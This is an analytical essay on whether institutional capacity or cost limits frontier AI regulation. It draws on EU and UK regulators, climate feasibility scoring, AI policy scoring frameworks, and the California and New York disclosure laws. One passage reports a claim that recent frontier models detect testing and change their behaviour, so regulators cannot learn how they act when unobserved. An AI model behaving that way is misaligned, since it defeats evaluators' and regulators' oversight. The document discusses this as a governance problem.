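# Institutional Capacity and Cost as Limits on Frontier AI Regulation

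## What capacity and cost mean, and when one of them limits regulation

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. Frontier AI regulation consists of the legal duties that governments place on developers of this technology, and the work public bodies do to specify those duties, check whether developers meet them, and act when they do not. A regime (a set of rules and the bodies that run them) needs officials who understand the technology and have the power to act. It also costs money, both for the government that runs it and for the developers it regulates. A shortage of such officials or the cost can limit what the regime achieves, and the remedies differ. More funding will do very little if the problem is hiring rather than the budget.

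The words "at a given time" settle an old ambiguity about which models count as frontier models. In their summary of workshops that two Washington think tanks ran in 2023, Toner and Fist distinguished models at or beyond the current cutting edge from any model above some level of risk, and thought the first definition was a more feasible basis for regulation. A fixed risk threshold would eventually cover models far behind the state of the art, so an office with few staff would have to watch a growing list of models.

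Several kinds of public body deal with frontier AI. A regulator with legal powers, such as the European Commission's AI Office, can investigate a developer and compel it to change its conduct. The AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. A technical institute studies and tests models but cannot give developers orders. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, describes itself as a research organisation within a government department. In the United States, a state enforcement office, which may be part of the attorney general's department, applies that state's statute to developers that do business there.

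### The parts of institutional capacity

Institutional capacity is a public body's ability to carry out its tasks, and it has three parts. Staffing is the number of people the body has, measured in full-time equivalents (one equals a year's work by one full-time employee). Technical expertise is their ability to do the specific work, such as designing a test for dangerous capabilities or spotting what a developer's own test left out. Enforcement reach is a regulator's ability to detect a breach and have it corrected or punished, which depends on its legal powers, access, jurisdiction and speed.

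Strength in one part of capacity does not make up for weakness in another. AISI, for example, has expertise but not much reach. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) described the new body as "not a regulator", with voluntary channels for sharing information and no responsibility for release decisions. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed "lack of statutory powers for model access" among the gaps in British safeguards. AISI's work depends on voluntary cooperation and on its ability to attract talent, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* (2026). The committee wants a separate statutory regulator alongside AISI.

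That dependence has already interrupted testing. The Trump administration at one point blocked testing bodies outside the US from accessing frontier models, and AISI had resumed its tests by October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Extra evaluators would not have ended the interruption. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the British government has since proposed a clause that would let it inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

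The EU AI Office has roughly the opposite profile, with considerable powers but possibly too few people to use them. Developers' duties under the Act began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the powers it now has, which include demanding documents, getting access to models for evaluation, and ordering developers to reduce risks. Fines can reach €15 million or, for companies with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3 percent of that turnover. The policy group Pour Demain found the Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

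### Three costs under one word

"Cost" covers at least three things in arguments about AI regulation. Public cost is what a government spends to run a regulatory regime. Compliance cost is what a developer spends on staff, testing, security and paperwork to meet a rule. The cost of delay is the revenue, progress or competitive position a developer loses by training or releasing a model later.

The costs of a single rule to the government, in compliance, and from delay can differ by orders of magnitude. Suppose a rule required twenty officials to spend three months reviewing each new model before release. At $200,000 a year each, their time would cost the government $1 million. The developer might spend $10 million on tests and paperwork. If the model would have earned $1 billion a month, the review would delay $3 billion in revenue, and if a tenth of that went permanently to competitors,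 the developer would lose $300 million. The public cost therefore hardly matters compared with a shortage of reviewers, but the cost of delay matters a great deal.

If the review team is half the size and the work divides evenly, the review takes six months. The public cost stays at $1 million, because half as many people work for twice as long, but the cost of delay doubles to $600 million. The rule is the same, so the extra $300 million comes from the regulator's staff shortage, although in the developer's accounts it looks like a cost of regulation.

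Cost also affects capacity. Toner and Fist listed agencies' lack of capacity and an excessive burden on developers as separate obstacles to regulation, and they worried that such a burden would lead developers to find creative ways to build systems outside the regime. If they are right, a regulator needs more staff to enforce an expensive rule than a cheap one, because it has more evasion to detect.

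### The loosening test

In optimisation theory, a constraint is binding when the best available solution lies exactly at its limit, and slack otherwise. For a regulatory regime, the term can be used more loosely to mean the limit that, if relaxed, would most increase what the regime can achieve. Analysts can identify it by comparing how much more the regime would achieve if each limit were relaxed in turn while the others stayed fixed.

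An invented regulator shows how this works. It has money for 100 posts at the highest pay that civil-service rules allow, €100,000 a year, and it fills 60 of them, because only 60 qualified people will work for that. Its staff is the smaller of two numbers:

$$S = \min\left(\frac{B}{w},\; N(w)\right)$$

where *B* is the budget, *w* the pay per post and *N(w)* the number of qualified people who accept that pay. With invented values for *N*, and the same pay for everyone:

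| Change | Budget | Pay per post | Posts the budget covers | People who accept | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | €10m | €100,000 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Budget up 20% | €12m | €100,000 | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| Pay ceiling up 25% | €10m | €125,000 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Both | €12m | €125,000 | 96 | 80 | 80 |
| Pay ceiling up 50% | €10m | €150,000 | 66 | 95 | 66 |

At the start, the pay ceiling, not the budget, limits how many people the regulator can employ. Raising the budget by 20 per cent would only add twenty vacancies it cannot fill. Raising the pay ceiling lets it hire twenty more people without new money, because it was leaving €4 million a year unspent. Of that sum, €1.5 million goes on raises for the existing 60 staff and €2.5 million on the recruits' pay, so each additional person costs €200,000 a year.

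The last two rows show that loosening one limit at a time can wrongly suggest that neither matters. Once pay has risen to €125,000, both limits apply at once. A larger budget alone adds only vacancies, and higher pay alone shrinks the staff to 66 because the same money covers fewer posts. But a budget of €12 million with pay of about €137,000 would support 87 people, if that many accept at that rate. When single changes don't help, it is worth testing them in pairs.

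Staff numbers are also only a proxy for what the regime achieves. If this regulator has no right to see the models it oversees, it may complete no more investigations with 80 officials than it did with 60. The binding constraint is then a missing legal power rather than pay or budget.

### How money turns into capacity

An economist could object that capacity is just a form of cost, since any government that pays enough can get the officials it wants. In philosophy, David Wiens similarly models all limits on political action as limits on resources, by analogy with the production possibility frontier, the boundary of what an economy can produce from given inputs. Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, replies that this "effectively treats everything as a resource", and that it is more informative to separate materials and technology from motivation and institutions.

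The objection is partly right, because money can buy some capacity. But it is still useful to compare the two, because money doesn't buy capacity at a steady rate or without delay. Pay rules can reduce the rate to zero, as in the example. Hiring also takes time. If recruitment and security vetting last nine months, twenty new officials supply only five full-time equivalents in their first year. The number of specialists is also limited at any given date. Once that limit is reached, higher pay mostly moves the same people between employers, and only training, which is slower than hiring, adds to the total.

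Enforcement reach is harder to buy than staff. Money can pay for lawyers and secure computers, but the right to inspect a model comes from a legislature, and access to a foreign company's model may depend on another government. The useful questions about capacity and cost are therefore how quickly spending adds capacity and at what point more spending stops adding it.

### Feasible, desirable, and for whom

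Whether a regime could work is a separate question from whether it is desirable. A strict licensing scheme might do a lot of good even if no existing agency could run it, and a register of models might be easy to run but do little good. *A multidimensional feasibility evaluation of low-carbon scenarios* (Brutschin, Pianta and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction. It rates scenarios for cutting carbon emissions and finds that institutional limits are a main source of concern. It defines feasibility as the degree to which a scenario lies within a society's capacity for change in a given period, and leaves the scenario's compatibility with wider social goals to a separate assessment.

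Philosophers have worked out the concept in more detail. *On the Notion of Political Feasibility* (1975) called a proposal feasible if it satisfies all relevant constraints, and criticized the use of "political feasibility" as far looser than that of economic or technical feasibility. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility* (2012), tie feasibility to an agent acting in a particular historical context and offer two tests, which Hamlin quotes in full. Under the binary test, an outcome is infeasible if the action to bring it about conflicts with a hard constraint. The scalar test compares the remaining outcomes. Bringing about *O*₁ is more feasible for one agent than *O*₂ is for another if, given the soft constraints, *O*₁ is more probable, assuming each agent tries.

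Hard constraints come from logic and physical law. For example, no agency, whatever its budget, could carry out a statute that required developers to test a language model on every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that such models process), there are about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs of just 20 tokens, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Soft constraints are economic, institutional and cultural, such as pay ceilings, slow recruitment and missing statutory powers. They lower the chance of success, but people can change them.

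A government can stop a developer from publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, if it has the legal power to do so before publication. The Society for Computers & Law reports evidence to MPs that some published models cannot reliably be recalled once people have widely copied them.

Whether a constraint limits regulation also depends on who faces it. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, defends the two tests and stresses that resources are relative to agents. His example is health reform in the United States, which is a vast undertaking for a group of volunteers but requires only a vote from a senator. Similarly, the head of a regulator must work within a pay ceiling that the legislature can amend. A claim that a regime is infeasible is therefore incomplete unless it specifies for whom and when.

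On Silva's account, much of what people call cost does not limit feasibility. He counts other people's motivation among the soft constraints, but not the agent's own motivation or what the agent would lose by acting. A senator who will lose her seat over a vote can still cast it. He acknowledges that some philosophers disagree. By this reasoning, a government that could fund a regulator but prefers not to has made a judgement about desirability. Costs that fall on developers do affect feasibility, because they give developers reasons to resist, litigate or move abroad, and so lower the odds that a regulator's efforts succeed.

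Wiens's objection applies directly to staffing. Because resources are finite, two outcomes may each be achievable alone but not together. Silva's answer is to assess one outcome at a time and consider combinations only when someone has to decide what to do. Regulators reach that stage quickly. If only 100 specialists are willing to work for any government in a given year (an invented figure), two offices that need 70 each can both write credible hiring plans, but at least one plan will fail. Hamlin calls the property these plans lack co-feasibility, and governments can easily overlook it when each studies only its own regime.

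Neither test comes with a way to estimate the probability, and Hamlin remarks that the account passes the difficulty on to the constraints and to the idea of trying. Gilabert (2017), in *Justice and Feasibility*, advises against picking a cut-off and calling everything above it feasible as a general policy, because two options on the same side of the cut-off can still differ a good deal in their chances. For example, a regulator that will probably have half its staff by the deadline and one that will probably have nine-tenths might both count as feasible, but a legislature would want to know which one it was getting.

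## Existing methods for scoring feasibility

The philosophers' tests rank outcomes by probability but give no way to estimate it. Climate researchers partly fill this gap by comparing the changes a scenario requires with those that countries and industries have managed before, then rating how far the scenario exceeds that record. Scoring systems for AI policy are newer and have a different purpose. They grade existing laws and institutions but don't assess whether a particular agency could handle a given workload by a given date.

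### Rating finished climate scenarios

Scenarios for cutting carbon emissions usually come from integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, the energy system and land use together. In the standard setup, a model computes the cheapest route to a temperature target, and that route may depend on fast cuts in countries whose governments struggle to enforce any environmental rule. Brutschin and colleagues rate the resulting scenarios for feasibility without changing the models.

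They start from six dimensions of feasibility in the 2018 special report on 1.5 °C of warming by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science. They drop the ecological dimension, which they treat as a question of desirability. For each of the other five, they choose indicators that describe what the scenario requires in each decade. They count 24 indicators, though their table has 23 rows, perhaps because the carbon price has both a level and a growth rate.

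| Dimension | Rows in the table | Example of an indicator | Thresholds for the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geophysical | 3 | Energy from biomass | Medium at 300 exajoules, high at 600 |
| Economic | 4 | GDP lost compared with a scenario without climate policy | Medium at 5%, high at 10% |
| Technological | 8 | Rise in wind's share of electricity | Medium at 10 percentage points, high at 20 |
| Socio-cultural | 7 | Fall in total energy demand | Medium at 10%, high at 20% |
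| Institutional | 1 | Quality of government, set against the fall in CO₂ per person | High if the governance index is below 0.6 and the fall exceeds 20% |

Each indicator gets a rating of low, medium or high concern in each decade. Most of the thresholds come from the authors' own analysis of past data, but some are closer to educated guesses. The thresholds for lost GDP, for example, are based on an analogy with government spending during the Covid-19 pandemic. The authors acknowledge that there is little evidence on behaviour change and emerging technologies. They also provide an online tool in which anyone can try other thresholds.

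The institutional indicator compares the emission cuts that a scenario assigns to a region in a given decade with the quality of government that other researchers project for that region in the same decade. A region with a weak government is therefore rated a high concern only if the scenario also assigns it large cuts. Each region is rated separately, and the ratings are then combined into a global figure.

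To combine ratings across indicators, decades and dimensions, they use the geometric mean, which multiplies *n* ratings and takes the *n*th root:

$$C = \left(c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_n\right)^{1/n}$$

They chose the geometric mean because it limits how far a good result in one dimension can compensate for a bad one in another, and they point to its use in the Human Development Index. But high numbers are good in that index and bad here, which reverses the effect. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, a scenario with two medium ratings scores 2, while one with a low and a high rating scores √3, or about 1.73, so the scenario with the serious problem appears less worrying. An ordinary average would give both a 2, so the choice of mean matters for any score that borrows this method for AI.

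The main comparison covers 90 scenarios from the IPCC's collection that reach the 1.5 °C target, many of them after temporarily exceeding it. Institutional concerns were clearly the most prominent. Almost none of the scenarios broke geophysical limits, and neither technology nor changes in behaviour raised major concerns, although many scenarios included too few behavioural indicators to be rated confidently. Economic concerns varied widely, partly because the models make different economic assumptions.

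The institutional concerns varied by region, which matters for the comparison with AI. They were modest in the OECD countries but major, around mid-century, in Asia, in the Middle East and Africa, and in a group of economies that includes Russia. Government effectiveness, meaning the quality of public services and the civil service, explained environmental performance better than the other aspects of governance examined, whatever the type of political regime.

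### What the institutional result rests on

This result could partly come from how the score is built. The institutional dimension has one indicator, whereas the technological dimension combines eight. A high rating on the institutional indicator gives a score of 3, but a high rating on one technological indicator, with the other seven low, gives the eighth root of 3, or 1.15, which is close to the minimum of 1. A scenario might therefore depend on an implausible expansion of carbon capture and still look technologically feasible, because low ratings for wind, solar and the others bring the score down.

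If every indicator had an equal and independent chance of being low, medium or high, a single indicator would reach the maximum score of 3 in a third of cases, while eight combined would reach it once in 6,561. The average scores would differ much less, at 2 for the single indicator and about 1.84 for the eight. The number of indicators therefore explains extreme scores better than it explains why a dimension scores high across many scenarios. The institutional score is also an average over regions and decades, which makes its extreme values less pronounced.

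The choice of indicator is a bigger worry. If the governance projections are wrong, or 0.6 is a poor cut-off, nothing else in the dimension corrects the error. Brutschin and colleagues report that the overall pattern held when they made the thresholds for every indicator stricter, but loosening the threshold for the institutional indicator alone would be a more informative test. Because a route to 1.5 °C requires steep emissions cuts almost everywhere, the indicator may mostly reflect which regions have low governance scores.

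Another reason institutions would stand out is that modelling teams already build in what they know about the cost and maturity of technologies, but mostly leave institutions out. The scenarios they publish therefore tend to pass technological tests. The finding is good evidence that modellers had neglected institutional capacity, but weaker evidence that capacity is a tighter limit than technology or cost, because the scenarios already accounted for those two.

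### Institutional limits inside the models

Bertram, Brutschin and colleagues (2024) later put the limits into the models themselves. *Feasibility of peak temperature targets in light of institutional constraints* uses 20 scenarios designed for eight integrated assessment models. Six of the scenarios cap total carbon dioxide emissions at 1,000 billion tonnes from 2018 until the world reaches net zero, which gives a better than 66 percent chance of keeping peak warming below 2 °C. These six show how much effort it takes to meet a fixed target under different limits. The other 14 show how low emissions can go in each model.

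The institutional limits depend on the World Bank's indicator of government effectiveness, which rates how well a government makes and implements policy. Other researchers have projected the indicator to the end of the century from income, education and gender equality. For each region in a model, the team averages the indicator across countries, weighted by population. This average sets the highest carbon price the region can impose and the fastest rate at which it can cut emissions. The carbon price represents all climate policy, including regulation and subsidies.

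Without feasibility constraints, the most ambitious scenarios had about a 50 percent chance of keeping peak warming below 1.6 °C. The constraints, chiefly the institutional ones, cut this to between 5 and 45 percent, depending on the model and the assumptions about institutions. These figures assume that every government does as much as the constraints allow, so they are not forecasts of what governments will do.

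The scenarios also allow a version of the loosening test, in which the institutional limits were the most restrictive of those in the models. When the team removed the institutional limits and kept the technological ones, nearly all the models again found routes with a better than even chance of staying below 1.6 °C. With the institutional limits in place, the chance was only 15 to 50 percent, even when the team relaxed the technological limits, assumed faster changes in energy demand, or did both.

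Carbon prices show how the limits interact. The next table covers the scenarios with the 1,000-billion-tonne cap. It gives the carbon price in the regions with the most capable governments as a multiple of the price on the cheapest route.

| Limits in the model | Carbon price in the most capable regions, for most models |
|---|---|
| Technological only | Changes by less than a factor of 2 |
| Institutional only | 2 to 3 times |
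| Technological and institutional | 3 to 4 times |
| Both, with lower energy demand and faster electrification | About 2 times |

Technological limits alone made less difference than the choice of model, but they became expensive when combined with institutional limits. If weaker governments can't cut emissions quickly, stronger ones have to reach net zero sooner, and then run into limits on how fast anyone can build wind and solar power. The invented regulator's pay ceiling and budget interacted in a similar way.

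In the pessimistic case, government effectiveness stays at its 2020 level. With the technological limits and slow changes in energy demand also in place, the world emits more than 1,000 billion tonnes before reaching net zero. Even the greatest effort possible within these limits then gives only a 30 to 50 percent chance of staying below 2 °C. The gap between the pessimistic and default cases measures how much the scenarios rely on governments becoming more effective. Plans for AI regulation often assume the same improvement, for example when a statute gives a new office duties that its present staff could not carry out.

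The paper's *Author Correction* (Bertram, Brutschin and colleagues, September 2024) does not affect these results. It fixes a sentence that had left out the lower end of a range of estimates for the damage caused by a tonne of carbon dioxide. It also fixes a supplementary figure that had shown means of those estimates instead of medians, along with some outdated data.

This study does not prove that capacity limits policy more than cost does. Bertram and colleagues list the economic dimension as a "result metric". In the scenarios with a fixed emissions cap, the models calculate the cost of meeting the cap, but a high cost never rules a scenario out. A fair comparison would limit total cost as well, then compare the effects of relaxing the cost limit and the institutional limit. The two limits also overlap in the study, because the institutional limit includes a cap on the carbon price. A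 government may be unable to impose a high price because it lacks competent officials or because voters refuse to pay.

The team deliberately prefers scenarios that cost more but are less likely to fail. This preference applies directly to regulation. The cheapest regime for frontier AI may rely on inspectors who have not been hired, and a more expensive one that needs fewer inspectors may be the better choice.

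### Where feasible futures begin and end

Bertram and colleagues explain their approach with a diagram, adapted from the climate policy researchers Jewell and Cherp, that sorts futures into nested groups. Possible futures are the widest group and include some that are imaginable only after several extreme disruptions. Plausible futures could occur under assumptions that are consistent with one another. Feasible futures are doable under realistic assumptions, and probable futures are those a forecaster would expect.

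On this account, a least-cost scenario can be plausible without being feasible. It may be internally consistent but assume that every government can act equally fast. Proposals for AI regulation can fail in the same way. A licensing scheme might have coherent rules and a sensible budget but assume that the licensing office will have a full staff of specialists when it opens.

The account also allows that something can be feasible even if nobody expects it to happen, so a low forecast does not prove that a regime is infeasible. The boundary of what is feasible is fuzzy and changes over time. Brutschin and colleagues, who also draw on Jewell and Cherp, warn that what looks hard today may become attainable, and they use their ratings to locate problems rather than to rule scenarios out. Bertram's team notes that influential earlier work in its field had concluded that staying below 2 °C required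 every country to act together from 2010. Countries did not do so, but clean technology improved faster than researchers had expected, and the target stayed within reach.

The title of Jewell and Cherp's 2023 paper refers to bridging the inside and the outside view. The inside view is based on the details of the case, such as an agency's tasks and hiring plan, and the outside view is based on how similar efforts have turned out. Estimating a regulator's future staffing requires both, since hiring plans tend to look achievable to the people who write them.

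The field's standard criteria have since moved towards a stricter use of evidence, but they don't cover institutions. *Scenario Evaluation Criteria* (Verpoort, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) provides a common, machine-readable set so that different research groups can apply the same standards. The set is hosted by the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC), a network of the research groups that build these models. IAMC's *Feasibility Concern* defines four outcomes: no concern, medium, high, and "not assigned" when a scenario doesn't report the variable.

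For the next few years, the thresholds come mainly from projects already under way. Nuclear plants and carbon-capture facilities take at least five years to plan and build, so a project that nobody has announced will not be running by 2030. IAMC's *Descriptions* rates concern about carbon capture as medium if a scenario needs more than the capacity operating or under construction plus about a fifth of what companies have planned, with a small margin for error. Concern is high if the scenario needs over 10 percent more than everything operating, under construction or announced. Solar power can be built quickly, and its threshold for high concern is more than twice the growth that market analysts expect.

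An older edition of the criteria, set out in IAMC's *Summary*, covered carbon capture, hydropower, nuclear, wind and solar. The 2026 update adds forests, land cover, biodiversity and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and it sets separate thresholds for regions. It still has no institutional criterion, even though Brutschin's team had found that institutions were the greatest concern. This is probably because the criteria test variables that models output, and most models have no variable for the competence of government ministries.

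### Scores for AI policy

In August 2026, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues published *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, the most detailed instrument for AI policy. They propose to score all of a country's official AI documents, including laws, strategies, guidance and budget commitments, as they stood on a stated date. They designed the framework around seven countries, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom, with the European Union for comparison. It has 25 criteria in five categories, and evaluators rate the parts of each criterion from 1 (absent) to 5 (fully specified).

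One category, effectiveness and feasibility, has six criteria: institutional capacity and authority, clarity, enforceability, measurability, resource requirements, and incentive alignment. Under institutional capacity, an evaluator looks for a clear mandate, staff, expertise, stable funding, and independence. Resource requirements cover administrative cost, technical infrastructure, workforce needs, and the burden on regulated companies. These criteria make it hard to compare capacity with cost, because staffing counts under both headings and resource requirements combine government spending with developer spending.

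By default, each category carries 20 percent of the total, and the criteria within a category count equally. Institutional capacity is one of six criteria in its category, so it carries one thirtieth of the total. If a country's score for capacity fell from 5 to 1, its overall score would drop by only 0.13 points. A country could have almost no one to enforce its AI laws and keep nearly the same total. The paper acknowledges the general danger and advises readers to start with the separate category results and analysts to test other weights.

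They have not yet scored a complete portfolio. Their one worked example concerns legal force. The EU AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would each score 5, and Singapore's voluntary framework would score 2. Legal force is a weak indicator of enforcement, because the EU's score would have been the same before and after the Commission gained its power to fine developers.

Prabhakar and colleagues state that they measure what a portfolio provides on paper. A well-drafted law can therefore score highly even if nobody enforces it, and an effective agency can score too low if it has published few procedures. If a statute creates 100 posts, an evaluator can cite them as evidence of staff whether or not anyone has filled them. The framework is still useful as a first check, because a regime that has no mandate or budget even on paper is unlikely to have officials at work.

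Its rule for missing information deserves copying. When evaluators can't find out whether a provision exists, they mark it "not scorable" rather than entering a 1, and they report how much of the framework they were able to score. AI agencies may publish little about vacancies or security clearances, so a score that treated missing information as failure would mark down secretive offices as well as understaffed ones.

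Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates six arrangements already in operation on six criteria: legitimacy, accountability, corrigibility (whether outsiders can correct or halt the system), non-domination (whether the people affected can contest decisions), subsidiarity (whether authority sits at the lowest level that works) and institutional resilience. The ratings use a four-level scale from strong to failing. The cases are ordered by how far the system's abilities exceed those of its overseers, from sentencing software in American courts to the voluntary commitments of frontier AI companies.

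He also compares two simpler cases. He rates accountability as strong for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews evidence before a medical device goes on sale and can order a recall afterwards. By early 2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 devices with AI components. He rates accountability for sentencing software as "strained", although the software is simple enough for any competent statistician to audit, because trade-secret claims keep auditors out and no authority has jurisdiction over all its uses. Better-trained officials would not fix this, because the courts and states that use the software lack enforcement reach.

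Frontier models raise a harder problem because, according to Rost, recent models detect when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour. He adds that even full access to a model's weights and training records is not enough to determine how it would behave when it is not being tested. A regulator could therefore have staff and access but still lack the expertise to judge what it sees. Across Rost's cases, legitimacy and non-domination were strained more consistently than corrigibility and resilience, which depended more on how well the institution was designed.

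Rost warns that the cases with the most capable AI also tend to have the weakest institutions, so his sample cannot show which of the two causes the strain. If weak institutions are the cause, new powers and more officials should help. But if overseers cannot follow what the systems do, these may help very little until testing methods improve. The ratings are all one person's judgement, as Rost acknowledges, and none measures how many people an institution needs or how soon.

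A simpler way to score a policy is to multiply the chance that a government adopts it by the good it would do if adopted. A policy with no chance of passing then scores zero, however effective it would be. But the estimate of effectiveness can hide an assumption that the agency has the capacity to carry the policy out. Suppose a licensing law has a 40 percent chance of adoption and would, with a full staff, remove 50 percent of some risk. The expected reduction is 20 percent. If there is only an even chance that the agency can do the work, and a failed agency achieves nothing, the expected reduction falls to 10 percent. The score should include the chance of implementation as a separate factor, so that readers can see how much of the benefit depends on hiring.

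### What carries over from climate

The comparison of demand with capacity applies well to AI regulation. A small agency is adequate if it has three models to review a year, but even a large one may be unable to cope if it has to review every update to every model. Counting projects in the pipeline also works. An agency's staff a year from now will come mainly from current employees, candidates in security vetting and hires into posts with an approved budget, just as nuclear power in 2030 will come from plants that exist or are under construction. A scenario that needs more people than all of these together should raise high concern.

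The measure of capacity used in climate research does not carry over to frontier AI. The climate constraints limit countries where government effectiveness is low, but frontier AI developers are few and work mostly in countries where it is high. In the model runs by Bertram and colleagues, Europe, North America and the Pacific members of the OECD have identical institutional limits. An AI score built on the same measure could not identify what the EU AI Office or the UK's AI Security Institute lacks, because it would rate them nearly the same although their strengths and weaknesses are roughly opposite.

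China is the main exception to this geography, and a regional score would mislead there too. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, independent assessments in mid-2026 put its leading systems three to eight months behind the best closed American ones. Brutschin's team found major institutional concerns for Asia as a whole, but it was measuring how well the continent could decarbonise, which is weak evidence about a particular regulator in Beijing. Prabhakar's team considers China able to add targeted AI rules quickly by building on its existing institutions for cybersecurity and data, and China brought rules on generative AI into force in August 2023.

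The national measure is useful as background because national government shapes what an agency can do. Agencies inherit pay scales from the civil service, and they need courts that will uphold their fines. But the measure cannot show whether a government has assigned anyone to the job. The United States, for example, has highly capable agencies but no comprehensive federal AI statute for them to enforce. Scoring a governance scenario therefore requires assessing the agency that would do the work: its filled posts, the tests its staff can run, and its legal powers over the developers in question.

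The timescales differ as well. Climate researchers rate change by the decade, which makes sense because government effectiveness shifts slowly. An AI agency can gain a legal power overnight or lose a third of its evaluators to a company within a year, and a national index would not reflect either change.

There is also much less evidence on which to base thresholds. Researchers can look up how fast dozens of countries have built wind farms, but only a handful of public bodies have ever tested or regulated frontier AI, and even the AI Security Institute is only a few years old. Thresholds will have to be based partly on regulators in other fields, such as the FDA. That comparison has limits, because most of the AI devices the FDA has authorised are narrow systems whose performance its reviewers can still assess.

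Finally, climate models have a common unit of effort, the carbon price, which lets researchers report that one set of limits makes a target three or four times harder to reach. AI regulation has no equivalent unit. For a regulator, the nearest substitute is probably the staff time needed, but estimating that requires first breaking the rules down into tasks.

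## From a governance scenario to a regulator's workload

The phrase "mandatory testing of frontier AI" is too vague to show how many officials the policy would need. An estimate requires five details: which developers the rules cover, what they must do, who checks compliance, what powers the checker has, and when the regime must be working, since hiring takes time. Small changes in these details can greatly change the workload. If two testing laws differed only in their size threshold, one might cover five developers and the other forty.

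### Five scenarios

The five scenarios below range from published paperwork to international inspection.

| Scenario | What developers must do | Who checks | Main power | Must work by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Disclosure and incident reporting | Publish safety plans and model reports, and report serious incidents | A state office and the attorney general | Civil penalties | January 2027 |
| 2. Government evaluation | Give officials access to each major model | A national regulator with its own testers | Ordering corrections | January 2028 |
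| 3. Independent audit | Hire an approved auditor and file the results | Private auditors, overseen by a regulator | Rejecting an audit, fines | January 2028 |
| 4. Approval before release | Apply, then wait for a decision | A national regulator with its own testers | Refusing release | January 2029 |
| 5. Verified limit on training | Keep training runs under an agreed size and admit inspectors | An international inspectorate | Reporting breaches to member states | January 2030 |

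The first scenario is already law in California and takes effect in New York in January 2027. The dates for the other four are assumptions. Government evaluation resembles what the EU AI Office can now do, and Illinois will require independent audits from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Scenarios 2 and 4 involve much the same testing but differ in what happens when officials fall behind. Under government evaluation, people can use the model while it waits for review, so the public bears the risk. If the model needs approval before release, it stays off the market and the developer bears the cost of delay.

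In 2023, Toner and Fist listed licences for training among the ideas that would be hard to put into law, partly because agencies lacked capacity. There was also no agreed set of tests for a law to require. They suggested starting with a register of models, run by a body that could serve as a "seed crystal" for a larger regulator. Developers would report the tests they already ran, and governments would gradually turn those into requirements.

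### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

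Both laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heavier duties apply to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk, protect their models' weights and respond to incidents. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. The two laws' frameworks and reports are identical, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

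The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act and ZwillGen's summary of SB 53 show that the laws differ more in their deadlines, penalties and organisation.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours in some cases | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
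| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who brings penalty cases | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Funding | No dedicated office funded by developers | Charges shared among large developers |

California gave the work to existing departments. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised incident report every year from 2027, and the Department of Technology must review the law's definitions annually, according to a California Legislature analysis. Lawmakers also weakened the bill before passing it. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. They dropped a requirement that developers publish risk assessments of models used only internally, although the Office of Emergency Services still receives confidential summaries.

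New York created the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) to administer its law. Large developers must register with DIGIT, renew their registration every two years, and send it summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every quarter. DIGIT can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to register. That comes to $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of any large developer's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the Attorney General can seek penalties only from large ones.

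Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026, about three months before the law takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Department staff with expertise in technology regulation and cybersecurity were already preparing for the law, and more full-time staff were due to join (WRFA, *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*). The state budget sets aside $10.4 million for computer systems and a compliance team (Finance.ua, *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*), but the state had not said how many people DIGIT would employ.

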